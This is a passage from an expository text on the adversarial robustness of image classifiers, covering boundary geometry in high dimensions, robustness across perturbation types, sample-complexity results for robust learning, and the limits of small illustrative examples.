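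Adversarial training lengthened these distances, but the boundary was still close in more than one direction. The training also changed which classes lay nearby. The mix of neighbouring classes became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 pair but for only six in the larger pair, so this finding is less reliable than the change in distance.

A drawing can also make a close boundary look remote. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.11 away. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical random step moves only about 1/55 of its length towards or away from the boundary, so the distance along a random direction that reaches it is typically about 6. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, show that one network's boundary near one image can look sharply curved, nearly flat or very far away, depending on which two directions define the slice being drawn.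 *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) helps explain this variety, since it found boundaries that were flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

A slice at least preserves the distances between the points it contains, but projecting the whole space onto a page does not. For example, a projection that drops the third coordinate puts $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,5)$ on the same spot. Two images on opposite sides of a boundary can therefore overlap in the plot, and images that look like neighbours can be far apart.

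Experimenters also cannot compare two networks by counting disagreements on a fine grid, as they easily can in the plane. Burfitt and colleagues point out that a grid with 100 steps per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $100^n$ in $n$ dimensions. Experimenters therefore have to compare the networks on a sample of inputs, and the result depends on where the sample comes from.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

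The measured distances are Euclidean, and the networks were trained against Euclidean changes. A boundary that is far away by this measure may be close by another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 32 attacks of five types, including small changes to every pixel, elastic distortions and JPEG-like artefacts. Robustness to one type did not always carry over to the others, and training against elastic distortions sometimes made a network more vulnerable to other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues then designed four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against them.

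Training against several types of change can make a network more robust to attacks it was not trained on. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021), the best networks trained against several measures of distance were almost twice as robust to a collection of unseen attacks as the best of the other networks. An image counted as a success only if it withstood every attack. Laidlaw (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the usual distances with one that approximates how different two images look to a person, and reports that training against it also protects against types of attack left out of training. Robustness to unseen attacks therefore depends on how broad the training adversary is. A drawing that uses only one measure of distance cannot show this.

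### The number of examples in high dimensions

Many of the calculations on small populations assume that the learner knows the population exactly. With a finite sample, robustness can require more data than accuracy does, and the difference can grow with the number of inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two equally common, spherical normal classes in $d$ dimensions. The class means are $\pm\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, and the standard deviation is of order $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough to find a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. If the adversary can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about

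$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples, up to constants and a factor of $\ln d$. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, so a better network can't avoid it.

An estimate of $\theta$ from one example is mostly noise. Most of this noise cancels when the classifier adds up evidence from thousands of input coordinates. An adversary who knows the weights can use each one to choose which way to shift its coordinate, so that the noise adds up instead. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights.

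A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let every coordinate of $\theta$ be $\pm1$, the standard deviation $0.6\,d^{1/4}$ and the budget 0.25. With 3,072 inputs, training on one example gives an ordinary error rate of about 0.3% but an adversarial error rate of about 41%. Four examples bring the adversarial error below 1%. With a million inputs, reaching that level takes 23 examples. The theorem establishes that the number of extra examples needed for robustness grows with dimension, but at the size of a CIFAR-10 image this version of the model needs only four examples instead of one. The difficulty seen in practice on CIFAR-10 probably has other causes too.

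Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. Large synthetic datasets are still a standard part of training, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses up to 50 million synthetic images.

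The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions stay the same when inputs are perturbed. Estimating the second part requires no labels.

Two results seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently prove that if some classifier in the family has zero robust error, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error, whatever changes the adversary may make. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend the result to families without a perfect classifier. In both cases, the rate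 is the same as for learning without an adversary.

These guarantees are compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result because they cover the worst possible population, where even ordinary learning needs many examples. Linear classifiers without an intercept on $d$ inputs have VC dimension $d$, so the guarantee requires on the order of $d$ examples with or without an adversary. Schmidt and colleagues' population is so easy that ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$, still far fewer than $d$.

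The method in the new proofs also differs from adversarial training in practice. It fits a robust classifier to each of many random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser cites an earlier proof that minimising the robust error on the training set can fail even for a family of VC dimension 1, because no algorithm that must return a single member of that family can succeed. The majority vote avoids this failure by producing a boundary that no single classifier in the family has.

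### Radii, flexible models and shifts outside the set

The effect of a given radius depends on the number of inputs and the dataset, so a radius that looks moderate in a drawing may not be moderate elsewhere. Changing every input by 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, moves a point a Euclidean distance of 0.04 with two inputs and 1.74 with 3,072. In Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, the budget that requires no extra data is $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ for $d$ inputs, which falls from 0.21 with two inputs to 0.034 with 3,072. In Paiton and colleagues' ordinary networks, a change of length 1 along the third direction was enough to reach the boundary for every CIFAR-10 image, but for only about 3% of the MNIST images.

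A radius can also be so large that an attack makes an image's original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network at the 8/255 budget. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The extrapolated accuracy of networks levels off near 90%, consistent with that estimate, so solving the last 10% of the benchmark may be neither possible nor worthwhile.

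The effect of example weights on the two moons showed that results from a model too simple for its data may not carry over to a flexible network. A calculation on a known population cannot reproduce overfitting under attack, which occurred in Schmidt and colleagues' network. Its boundary was correctly placed around the training images but not around many of the test images.

The real change may also lie outside the ambiguity set. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) notes that one form of DRO allows only for covariate shift. In most of the population pairs that Liu and colleagues examined, accuracy fell mainly because the relation between inputs and labels changed. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) objects that a fixed allowance for each example lets every example take its worst value at the same time and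 treats all features as equally likely to shift. The paper instead uses one budget shared by all examples, with a separate cost for each feature. A larger radius would not fix either mismatch, because training would still prepare the model for the wrong kind of change.

### What a small example can establish

Small examples are still useful, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, used simple normal and binary data to prove that more training data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models. Many researchers had expected more data always to narrow it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can even lower the robust model's own accuracy on unaltered inputs. This is less surprising given the 80/20 population, where more data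 brings each method closer to its own best threshold and those thresholds differ (0.693 and 1.386 at a budget of 0.5).

Small cases with known answers are also useful for checking methods of measurement. Paiton and colleagues first tested their curvature formula on spheres. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is 0.1, their formula was correct to within rounding error. One formula from earlier work on neural networks was off by 0.01 on average, and another by about 150,000. These errors would have been harder to see in a complicated network. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed the right values for their own cases.

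Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that lower curvature causes robustness, and tested this by training networks with a direct penalty on the curvature of the loss and no adversarial examples. A one-dimensional example shows why this might work. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the prediction, and its slope at the image is 1. The boundary is then 1 away if the loss is linear, but only 0.5 away if its curvature is 4. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 0% after ordinary training, 36.3% with the curvature penalty and 43.7% with adversarial training. Lower curvature seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

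Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity of their models as a strength, partly because a lower bound for a simple problem also applies to any harder problem that contains it. In their second model, where inputs are only $-1$ and $+1$, robust linear classifiers need many examples, but rounding each input to the nearer of the two values before classifying removes the need for the extra examples. They predicted that rounding would also help on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to a standard network gave nearly the best robustness then known against a budget of 0.1. These results give no reason to expect rounding to help on colour photographs, where intermediate values carry much of the information.
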